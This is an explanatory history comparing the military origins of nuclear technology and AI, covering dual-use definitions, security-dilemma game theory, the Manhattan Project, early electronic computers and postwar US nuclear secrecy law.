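# The military origins of artificial intelligence and nuclear technology, and their effect on secrecy, incentives and racing

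## What is meant by military origins

Nuclear technology and artificial intelligence (AI) are both dual-use, meaning that each has civilian and military applications. Nuclear technology relies on fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A power reactor keeps this reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to generate electricity. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies so fast that it releases its energy in an explosion within about a millionth of a second.

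AI is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. For decades, programmers wrote much of the knowledge these systems needed by hand. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the dominant method of at least the past decade is deep learning, which steadily improves with more data and computing power. The same face-recognition system can help people sort photos or help a military select targets. Export law covers both AI and nuclear technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2013), in *"Dual Use" and Other Types of Items Subject to the EAR*, defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction.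 The European Union's list of dual-use goods includes nuclear materials and computers, according to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual Use Export Controls*.

The term "military origins" covers two technologies that differ in how easily peaceful work can be separated from military work. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that both need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large AI model). But they see a sharp line between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The line is less sharp than they suggest, since France extracts plutonium to make fuel for civilian reactors. They find no such line for AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

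*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) explains the difference by the breadth of the technology. It calls AI a likely "general purpose technology", like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads to many uses across industries, and has its main effect through the changes it prompts in other technologies. All general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but nuclear power is dual-use without being general-purpose. A state can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. A general-purpose technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so the civilian economy drives its development, and a military has to draw on civilian talent and investment even where it paid for the early work.

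### Idea, money and purpose

"Military origin" can mean that the idea for a technology arose in military work, that the military paid for it, or that people built it for military use. These often occur together, but not always.

British radar is an example of a military idea. In 1935 the Air Ministry asked physicists whether radio waves could disable an aircraft, and they replied that radio could not do this but might well locate one. A German engineer had already patented a ship detector based on a similar principle in 1904. The transistor is an example of military money behind a civilian idea. It came from Bell Labs, whose main job was to develop telephone systems, and Ding and Dafoe cite historical work on the US Army Signal Corps as an important promoter of its development. The atomic bomb is the clearest example of military purpose. Chemists in a civilian institute in Berlin discovered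 fission, and the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, turned it into a weapon.

AI does not fit any one of these senses neatly. A private foundation helped pay for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, but much of the later funding was military. Whether the work also had a military purpose has to be judged programme by programme.

Each sense of "military origins" could have different effects. Military funding for a university mathematician may come with no secrecy requirements and no expectation of a weapon, whereas a team building a warhead will keep its designs secret whoever funds the work. A technology's military origin also does not show that military investment was necessary. Steam engines and electricity, as Ding and Dafoe note, had commercial origins, so technologies with such broad uses can develop without it.

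### The test for a by-product

People often call the civilian benefits of military research by-products. Here, the word strictly means benefits that a programme yields but that its sponsors would not have paid for at that scale. Applying this definition requires asking whether the military sponsor would have paid as much without any civilian use, and whether civilian buyers would have paid without any military use. The answers give four cases.

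| | Civilian buyers would have paid anyway | Civilian buyers would not have paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Military would have paid as much anyway** | Independent demand | Civilian by-product |
| **Military would have paid less, or nothing** | Civilian-led | Joint venture |

Civilian satellite navigation was a by-product of military work when the US Defense Department began GPS in the 1970s. The department wanted the system for its own forces, and no motorists' group or shipping line was going to finance a constellation of satellites. The European Union later paid for Galileo, its own system under civilian control, so a claim that a civilian technology is a military by-product should include a date.

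Wireless telegraphy before the First World War is close to a case of independent demand, since navies and passenger lines each bought sets for their own reasons. A civilian-led case is the graphite fibre that Japanese firms made in bulk for tennis rackets and golf clubs. The political scientist Richard Samuels described it in a mid-1990s conference session that the National Research Council published as *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997). The firms developed their expertise making sporting goods and then met military aerospace standards, often at lower cost, so the military benefit was a by-product of civilian production.

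Pure joint ventures are harder to find. At the same session, Lance Glasser of ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, argued that the military could not sensibly build dedicated plants for flat-panel displays and that only a technology base shared with commerce would meet its needs. This satisfies the military half of the test. On the civilian side, however, buyers of portable computers were already buying such screens from Japanese manufacturers. The case is therefore a joint venture only if the benefit in question is a display industry in the United States, rather than the displays themselves.

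Both questions concern what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence can only be indirect. It consists of budgets, the reasons sponsors gave when they asked for money, and the behaviour of other buyers at the time. The sponsors' reasons need particular care because they may have been chosen to suit the audience. Glasser said that ARPA looked first for a compelling military need, then considered whether investment would make a difference, and then looked for the most affordable approach, which was usually dual-use where that could work. On this account, civilian use was a way of getting more for the military's money. But earlier in the same session Bill Andahazy, who worked for the House of Representatives, had said that Congress was steering technology spending back towards military purposes and had taken a prominent dual-use programme out of the 1996 budget. An ARPA official speaking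 to that audience had good reason to put military need first. Sponsors facing a different audience may have had equally good reason to emphasise civilian benefits.

Two further terms describe how technology moves between military and civilian use. A spin-off is technology that passes into civilian use after the military has developed it, as when the ARPANET, ARPA's computer network, grew into the internet. A spin-on moves from civilian markets into the armed forces, as graphite fibre did. Neither term specifies who would have financed the technology otherwise. Civilian buyers might have financed a spin-off a few years later anyway, in which case it is not a by-product in the strict sense.

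Technology can also move from commercial to military use, which is called spin-on. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century*, a research paper from the University of Pennsylvania, treats AI as a spin-on, although the Pentagon had supported the field for decades. Samuels gave a much older example, saying that nobody invented the wheel for the Roman chariot but that the spoked wheel was a different case. Andahazy thought it pointless to classify technologies this way, because a department that needs a chip does not care where it came from. That is reasonable for a buyer, but the direction and date of the transfer are most of the evidence for how a military origin affected a technology.

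### Races and the security dilemma

A technology race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or takes more risk, because it fears that another will get there first. Two firms that hurry only because customers are waiting are not racing in this sense. An arms race is a technology race or a build-up in which rival states respond to each other's weapons. Leaders' beliefs can be enough to start one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of cheap autonomous weapons. If leaders come to think that the number of these weapons decides wars, the pressure to out-produce a rival grows, whether or not they are right.

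The security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observed that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

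In a simple example of the mechanism, two states, A and B, must each choose to arm or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, where higher numbers are better; B's values mirror A's. The middle column ranks the outcomes as in the "stag hunt", a story from Rousseau that Jervis used, in which hunters who all stay at their posts will share a stag, but any of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the others with nothing. The right-hand column ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma.

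| What the two states do | Stag hunt: value to A | Prisoner's dilemma: value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| A arms, B holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B arms | 1 | 1 |

In both games the two states would rather both hold back than both arm. The games differ in the top two rows. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is each state's first choice, so A gains nothing by arming if B holds back. A's only reason to arm is the fear that B will arm while A holds back, which is the outcome in the bottom row.

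The strength of that fear depends on trust. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. On average, holding back is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2p for holding back and 2 + 2p for arming, so arming is better by one point however much A trusts B. Reassurance can therefore lead states in a stag hunt to hold back, but states in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable treaty or the prospect of facing the same choice repeatedly. Jervis thought that repetition could make the prisoner's dilemma behave much like a stag hunt.

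The security dilemma causes harm by lowering p. Suppose A buys a few weapons purely as insurance. B can see the weapons but not A's motives, so it lowers its estimate of A. Once that estimate drops below one half, B arms too. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 they wanted.

A's choice also depends on how much it would lose by trusting B wrongly. If the bottom row were worth −5 instead of 1, because an unarmed state might not survive, A would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. Jervis regarded the potential harm from being exploited as the strongest driver of the dilemma. States that could survive being exploited can wait to see what others do.

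Jervis also found a case in which officials considered only three of the four outcomes. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army weighed building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis remarked that omitting the possibility that neither would build strongly biased the analysis.

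*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of relations between states, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences writers attribute to it. The games still help distinguish terms, but showing that two real states were playing one of them requires evidence of what each government wanted and what it believed about the other.

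These terms do not always apply together. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) holds that competition over AI can be a security dilemma even if it does not amount to an arms race. Rendall and colleagues report that a story of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States fears a race that China has not joined. That is not yet a race by the definition used here, but it could lead to one.

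### Three inferences to test

Writers on both technologies often move from the fact of a military origin to conclusions about how the technology must develop.

A technology's military origins may suggest that secrecy is natural to it, because an advantage over an enemy lasts only until the enemy has it too. This reasoning applies better to technology built for a military purpose than to technology that only received military money. AI and nuclear technology make a good comparison because their sponsors overlapped. If military-funded AI researchers published freely while nuclear scientists with similar sponsors could not, the money alone did not produce the secrecy. Companies also keep trade secrets, so a closed laboratory is weak evidence of a military past.

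Another inference from military origins is that racing is natural, so restraint amounts to surrender. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation at home. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The argument could be true even though it is politically convenient. But the case for a race to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues set it out, rests on the belief that whoever arrives first might dominate the world, and that belief would be just as persuasive if a civilian company had invented AI. Anyone who attributes the racing to military origins would have to show that those origins changed what the rivals wanted, what they feared or which options they considered.

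The last is that civilian benefit is secondary. Programmes that had both aims from the start offer some support for this. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that political pressure made it hard to stop defence needs from squeezing out commercial ones in the Technology Reinvestment Project, a Clinton-era scheme to develop commercial technologies that the military also needed. But "secondary" can mean that the benefit was unintended or that it was small, and neither implies the other. GPS was a by-product by the test above, yet its civilian users now far outnumber its military ones.

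## 1938 to 1945: the atomic bomb and the first electronic computers

### From fission to the Manhattan Project

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists at a civilian institute in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled to Sweden that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). No army had asked for this work. Hahn published almost immediately, although he was worried about the Nazi government.

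The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had already thought of a chain reaction in London in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". He applied for a patent and in 1936 gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The discovery of fission supplied the reaction he had been looking for. By then he was in New York, where he tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller argued with Fermi, who wanted to publish but accepted the majority's view. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to wait, and its articles in *Nature* that spring showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week after the second article appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject.

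Nuclear secrecy began with a refugee who feared how Hitler might use the physics. Everyone in the dispute over publication was a civilian, and no military sponsor had asked any of them to withhold their results.

Szilard later had more success with Fermi, whom he persuaded not to publish his measurements of graphite, but it is hard to say how much this mattered. Graphite and heavy water (water whose hydrogen carries an extra neutron) can both serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Ord thinks that withholding the measurements probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites recent work that weakens this claim. That work found that the Germans had measured their own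 graphite correctly and that it contained more impurities than American graphite. They might still have learned from Fermi's figures that purer graphite would work. But Soviet physicists published accurate values in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

The silence was also incomplete. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a letter on how to make a bomb from what is now called plutonium. But the next month Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium. According to Popp and colleagues, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker learned from this article that element 93, which he had been considering as an explosive, decays too quickly to be used as one. The German project then did nothing with the discovery for a year and a half.

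In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. The letter led to a committee but little money. The stronger case came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, worked out in early 1940 that a bomb made of almost pure uranium-235 could use fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, the uranium would heat up and fly apart before much of it had split. They estimated that a bomb would need only "a pound or two" of uranium, where earlier estimates had been in tons. In a memorandum to the British government, they argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They said Britain should therefore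 start work at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

A British committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. It estimated that each bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants eventually cost more than forty times as much. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, put the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about MAUD's findings. Lawrence and Oliphant then argued in Washington for building the bomb, and in September 1942 the US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project.

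Ord estimates that the United States spent $1.83 billion on the atomic bomb between the discovery of fission and August 1945, all but $15 million of it in the last three years. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and the total was about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, or nine days of American war spending. The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000. About 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly to separate uranium-235, and 20 per cent went to plutonium production at Hanford in Washington state. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 per cent.

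### What Germany decided in 1942

The German army took over fission research at the start of the war. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* dates the first meeting of its "Uranium Club" to 16 September 1939, under the physicist Kurt Diebner. For two years the club studied reactors and ways to separate uranium. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The introduction and conclusion of the army's February 1942 review praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but Popp and colleagues found that the technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, contained no work on producing plutonium or on the physics of a bomb. The army handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council.

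In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, was sceptical about a bomb, and the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats that meeting as the end of the idea. Speer instead funded the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, while all German nuclear research during the war cost an estimated 10 million. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

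Historians disagree about how to describe the German effort. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) calls it a nuclear weapons programme whose scientists knew what they were doing. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) reproduces a talk that Heisenberg gave to officials in February 1942, which shows that he understood how to obtain material for a bomb. Popp and colleagues reply that the programme did not fail, because it "was never started". In their view, nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch and Peierls memorandum, so no official had a sound basis for deciding whether to build a bomb.

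The scientists' own testimony is of limited help. After the war the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with microphones in its walls. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker describes how they first disbelieved the news of Hiroshima and then argued about motives. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe this, and the physicist Erich Bagge privately called it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Whatever the scientists wanted, neither side in the dispute claims that Germany made an industrial effort to build a bomb, which is what matters for the question of a race.

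Popp and colleagues use the costs of the Manhattan Project to assess whether Germany could have built an atomic bomb. They rule out a uranium bomb, since Oak Ridge alone cost about $1.2 billion, roughly one and a half times as much as the V-2, and a plant of that size in Germany would have been an easy target for Allied bombers. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if a tightly organised programme had begun by about mid-1940 and met no serious delay. German industry made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, whereas the test reactor at Oak Ridge held about 100 tonnes.

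### What the Allies knew, and when

Many physicists in America believed that Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. Germans had discovered fission, and Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were leaders in the field. Allied intelligence also knew that Germany was collecting heavy water. As The New York Review of Books explains, nobody could think of a use for it other than a chain reaction.

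German scientific journals contained reassuring evidence for the Allies. They printed some 500 articles on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read these journals in Britain early in the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs surveyed another six months of them and found little to alarm them. In the United States, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer in March 1944 about a German paper which suggested that its authors were far behind, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance. Popp and colleagues, who describe these documents, accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated them as proof. They also think that the Americans never studied the German literature systematically. Ord finds it puzzling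 that the Allies put so much effort into sabotaging the Norwegian plant and so little into spying on the project that used its heavy water.

Ignorance of Germany's progress could set off new weapons work. In late 1942, after Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, American scientists began to worry that Germany might already have a reactor and be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would make the best poison for American use. They stopped when further analysis made a German attack look unlikely.

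Firm evidence about Germany's bomb program came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent in with the advancing armies. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had held a university post. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) describes its agents pulling half-burned scraps of paper from a stove chimney and confiscating Weizsäcker's letters and calculations. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from these papers that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. According to Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, this was not completely certain until the spring of 1945.

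### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, says that he had joined to deter Hitler. He recalled, four decades later, hearing Groves remark over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. He did not claim to quote Groves exactly. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to go home.

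Rotblat later listed the reasons that others gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought that a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. In Rotblat's view, all these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and most scientists were content to leave the decision to others. The security staff insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, even after he had refuted their file accusing him of spying and they had admitted that it was worthless. His official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

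### Was it a race?

A technology race, as defined earlier, requires both sides to hurry. There was therefore no race after mid-1942, when Germany chose not to speed up its work just as the Allies sharply accelerated theirs.

Some conclude from this that, with no German bomb to deter, the Manhattan Project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because no government would have spent 0.4 per cent of GDP on such a speculative weapon in peacetime. They argue that the great powers might have found the bomb easier to control if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear war planner who turned against the weapons, thought the fear of a Nazi bomb was as unfounded as the later fear of a Soviet lead in missiles. Walker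 supports part of the argument, since he finds it hard to imagine either an American bomb in 1945 or the arms race that followed without the threat from Germany.

The decade is a guess, though. The physics was public by 1939, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union had each begun work for reasons of their own. Ord also argues that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew, because Germany had committed itself earlier and had the industrial capacity. As evidence of that capacity, he says that Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States spent on the bomb. The figures in Popp and colleagues do not support this. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, the V-2 cost about $800 million, less than half the cost of the bomb, although it was about as large a burden on Germany's smaller economy.

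His better argument concerns risk. If the worst outcome in the stag hunt described earlier, facing Hitler's bomb without one of your own, is worth −97 instead of 1, holding back is the better choice only for someone more than 99 per cent sure that Germany is holding back too. The −97 is arbitrary, but almost any number low enough to reflect the danger gives a similar answer. Nobody in London or Washington could have been that sure from physics journals in 1942. After Strasbourg they had reason to be, and by the same calculation stopping was now the better choice.

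The charge of racing against nobody is therefore weak against the people who began the work, and much stronger against those who continued in 1945 because of the German threat. Few people were still working for that reason by then. The war against Japan, the money and effort already spent, and the desire to see the bomb work had replaced it as motives, perhaps along with the wish to impress the Soviet Union.

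Better intelligence could have slowed the race or intensified it. Ord points out that news of the German decision in 1942 might have led some American scientists to stop, but that the Germans would very likely have expanded their own project if they had learned how much the Americans were doing.

Military origins explain little of the race to build the atomic bomb, because the fear of losing to Germany came first from civilian physicists. Most of them were refugees, and they spent two years trying to interest governments in the bomb. The army supplied money, organisation and a reason to finish.

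### Compartmentalisation

Groves organised the bomb project around secrecy. Under his rule of compartmentalisation, each worker knew only what their task required. An operator at Oak Ridge kept a dial's needle within a range without knowing that the machine was separating uranium. In his memoirs, Groves called the rule the heart of security and also defended it as efficient, because people who knew only their own part of the work would concentrate on that part.

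Compartmentalization could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a colleague visiting Oak Ridge found workers storing enriched uranium in solution, unaware that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Because water slows neutrons, a chain reaction can start with less uranium in solution than in dry form. Los Alamos had to insist that the army let someone explain the physics to the workers. Compartmentalization was less strict at Los Alamos itself, where Oppenheimer held regular meetings for scientists to discuss each other's problems.

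Secrecy also narrowed the advice that reached the government. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved policy on the bomb for a small committee, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss that policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, since much of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences came from the scientists. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea.

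The same secrecy prevented independent scientists from checking a small group's calculations. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it could not. But in 1954 American weapons scientists misjudged how lithium would react in a hydrogen bomb, and the test explosion was about three times as powerful as they had predicted.

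The spying at Los Alamos can be used to argue both for and against stricter limits on what each worker was told. Fuchs, who had moved there from Britain in 1944, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of the explosive lenses that squeezed its core. Groves could argue that Los Alamos leaked because people there talked too freely. But Greenglass worked on those lenses and Fuchs was a theorist on the bomb itself, so even under stricter limits they would have needed to see much of what they passed on. Ord reports estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Soviet scientists also inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb when they noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing.

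### Colossus, ENIAC and the EDVAC report

Electronic computers also came out of the war and had military sponsors. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office's research station, designed Colossus for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where the first machine began work in early 1944. It read punched paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted statistical patterns to help the codebreakers find the settings of the Lorenz machine, which the German high command used to encipher its teleprinter messages. Operators could change what it counted with switches and plugs, but it could do little besides codebreaking. Bletchley Park had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war.

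The US Army commissioned ENIAC in 1943 for its Ballistics Research Laboratory, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Gunners needed tables showing how far a shell would fly at each angle and in each wind, and a person with a desk calculator took about twenty hours to work out a single trajectory. John Mauchly and Presper Eckert of the University of Pennsylvania designed a machine with some 18,000 vacuum tubes that could do the same calculation in about thirty seconds. They finished it too late for the war. Its first large job, from December 1945, was calculating for Los Alamos whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

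The mathematician John von Neumann had arranged that job. He was an adviser to both projects, and he had learned from work on the plutonium bomb how much calculation weapons design required. In June 1945 he drafted a report on EDVAC, the machine that was to follow ENIAC under another army contract. Changing ENIAC's task meant resetting switches and moving cables, which could take days. EDVAC would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, so changing its task would only require loading new ones. The report divided such a machine into a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control unit, and equipment for input and output. Herman Goldstine, the army officer who oversaw the work, sent out copies with only von Neumann's name on them, although Eckert and Mauchly had contributed many of the ideas.

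The British government, by contrast, kept Colossus secret. After the war it had most of the machines broken up, and Flowers burned his drawings. The people who had built and run the machines said nothing about them until the 1970s. For thirty years hardly anyone outside British and American intelligence knew enough about Colossus to question ENIAC's claim to be first, and this influenced histories of computing. Communications of the ACM calls ENIAC the first programmable electronic computer, but Colossus was running almost two years earlier and would come first if it counts as one.

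Both governments had paid for a machine for the war, so military money alone cannot explain the difference in secrecy. Disclosure would have harmed Britain more. Anyone who learned about Colossus would learn which ciphers Britain could break and might stop using them, while an enemy would have gained very little from learning that the US Army could calculate trajectories quickly.

Colossus influenced later computing only through people who had seen it. Max Newman, who had led the section at Bletchley Park that used it, knew that thousands of vacuum tubes could work together reliably, at a time when many engineers doubted it. He set up a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester, where engineers ran the first program stored in an electronic memory in June 1948. He could not tell them how he knew such a machine was feasible. Flowers returned to telephone engineering and could not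 cite his work on Colossus to potential funders.

The EDVAC report reached people outside the project. Alan Turing referred readers to it in his design for a British computer, written at the end of 1945. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge read a borrowed copy in 1946, attended lectures at the University of Pennsylvania that summer, and had a stored-program machine running in 1949. Von Neumann's group at Princeton shared its plans for a similar computer, and other laboratories, including Los Alamos, built their own versions. Eckert and Mauchly lost the chance to patent the stored-program design because lawyers concluded in 1947 that distributing the report had amounted to publishing it. This left any firm free to use the design.

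## 1945 to 1963: nuclear secrecy and the arms race

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would run the Manhattan Project's plants and who could know how they worked. The army backed a bill that would have given officers a large role in running the plants, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

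Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The armed forces kept some influence, because an officer ran the weapons division and a committee of officers could appeal the Commission's decisions to the president through the secretaries of war and the navy. The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and every plant able to make enough of either for a bomb. It could lend material to universities and companies, but never enough for a weapon. It could also sell any usable energy released in making bomb material, which the Act called "byproduct power".

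Section 10 of the Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. All such data was secret until the Commission judged it harmless and released it. Lawyers later called this information "born secret". Unlike an ordinary military secret, it needs no official to classify it, so on a literal reading the rule covers a physicist with no government connection who works out a bomb design at home. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to help a foreign country faced up to twenty years in prison. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, this Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict information. The courts have never settled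 how much information the "born secret" rule covers. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources, but dropped the case when another publication printed similar material.

McMahon's original bill was more open. Its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information". Senators changed this to "Control of Information" after newspapers reported in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that General Groves may have leaked the story, although the FBI could also have been the source. Groves later played down how much the spies had achieved.

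A civilian Congress therefore wrote the strictest secrecy rule in American law in the same act that took the bomb away from the army. The bomb's military purpose explains why Congress wanted secrecy, but not why the rule also covered power generation. Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021) describes American nuclear secrecy as the result of repeated conflicts between ideals of scientific openness and fear of what openness might reveal.

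### Britain's own bomb

The Act also barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain lost the most from this ban. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to go on sharing atomic work after the war, but Zaidi and Dafoe recount that they kept the agreement so secret that even Truman did not know of it. He later ignored it. Congress had not seen the agreement when it passed the Act. According to British accounts, McMahon told Churchill years later that there would have been no such Act if he had known of the agreement.

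In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design team, and Britain tested its first bomb off Australia in October 1952. American secrecy had slowed the project and made it more expensive, because British scientists had to repeat work that some of them had watched Americans do. The US Atomic Energy Act was only one reason for the British programme. Ministers had approved a plutonium reactor in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the Act, and the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a British bomb so that Americans would have to treat his country as an equal. Congress allowed some sharing of Restricted Data in 1951, through an amendment in *Public Law 235*. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, when Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had much less to learn.

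### The plans for international control

Congress meant the bar on exchange to last only until international safeguards existed, and in 1946 the United States was proposing some. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants to draft a plan. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had run a public power authority in Tennessee. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, taught the others how a bomb worked and did most of the drafting.

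In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued that inspection alone would fail. As long as rival governments ran plants that could make bomb material, inspectors would have to prove that nobody was diverting any. The group proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than national governments, own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Cheating would then be easy to recognise, because an enrichment plant in anyone else's hands would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

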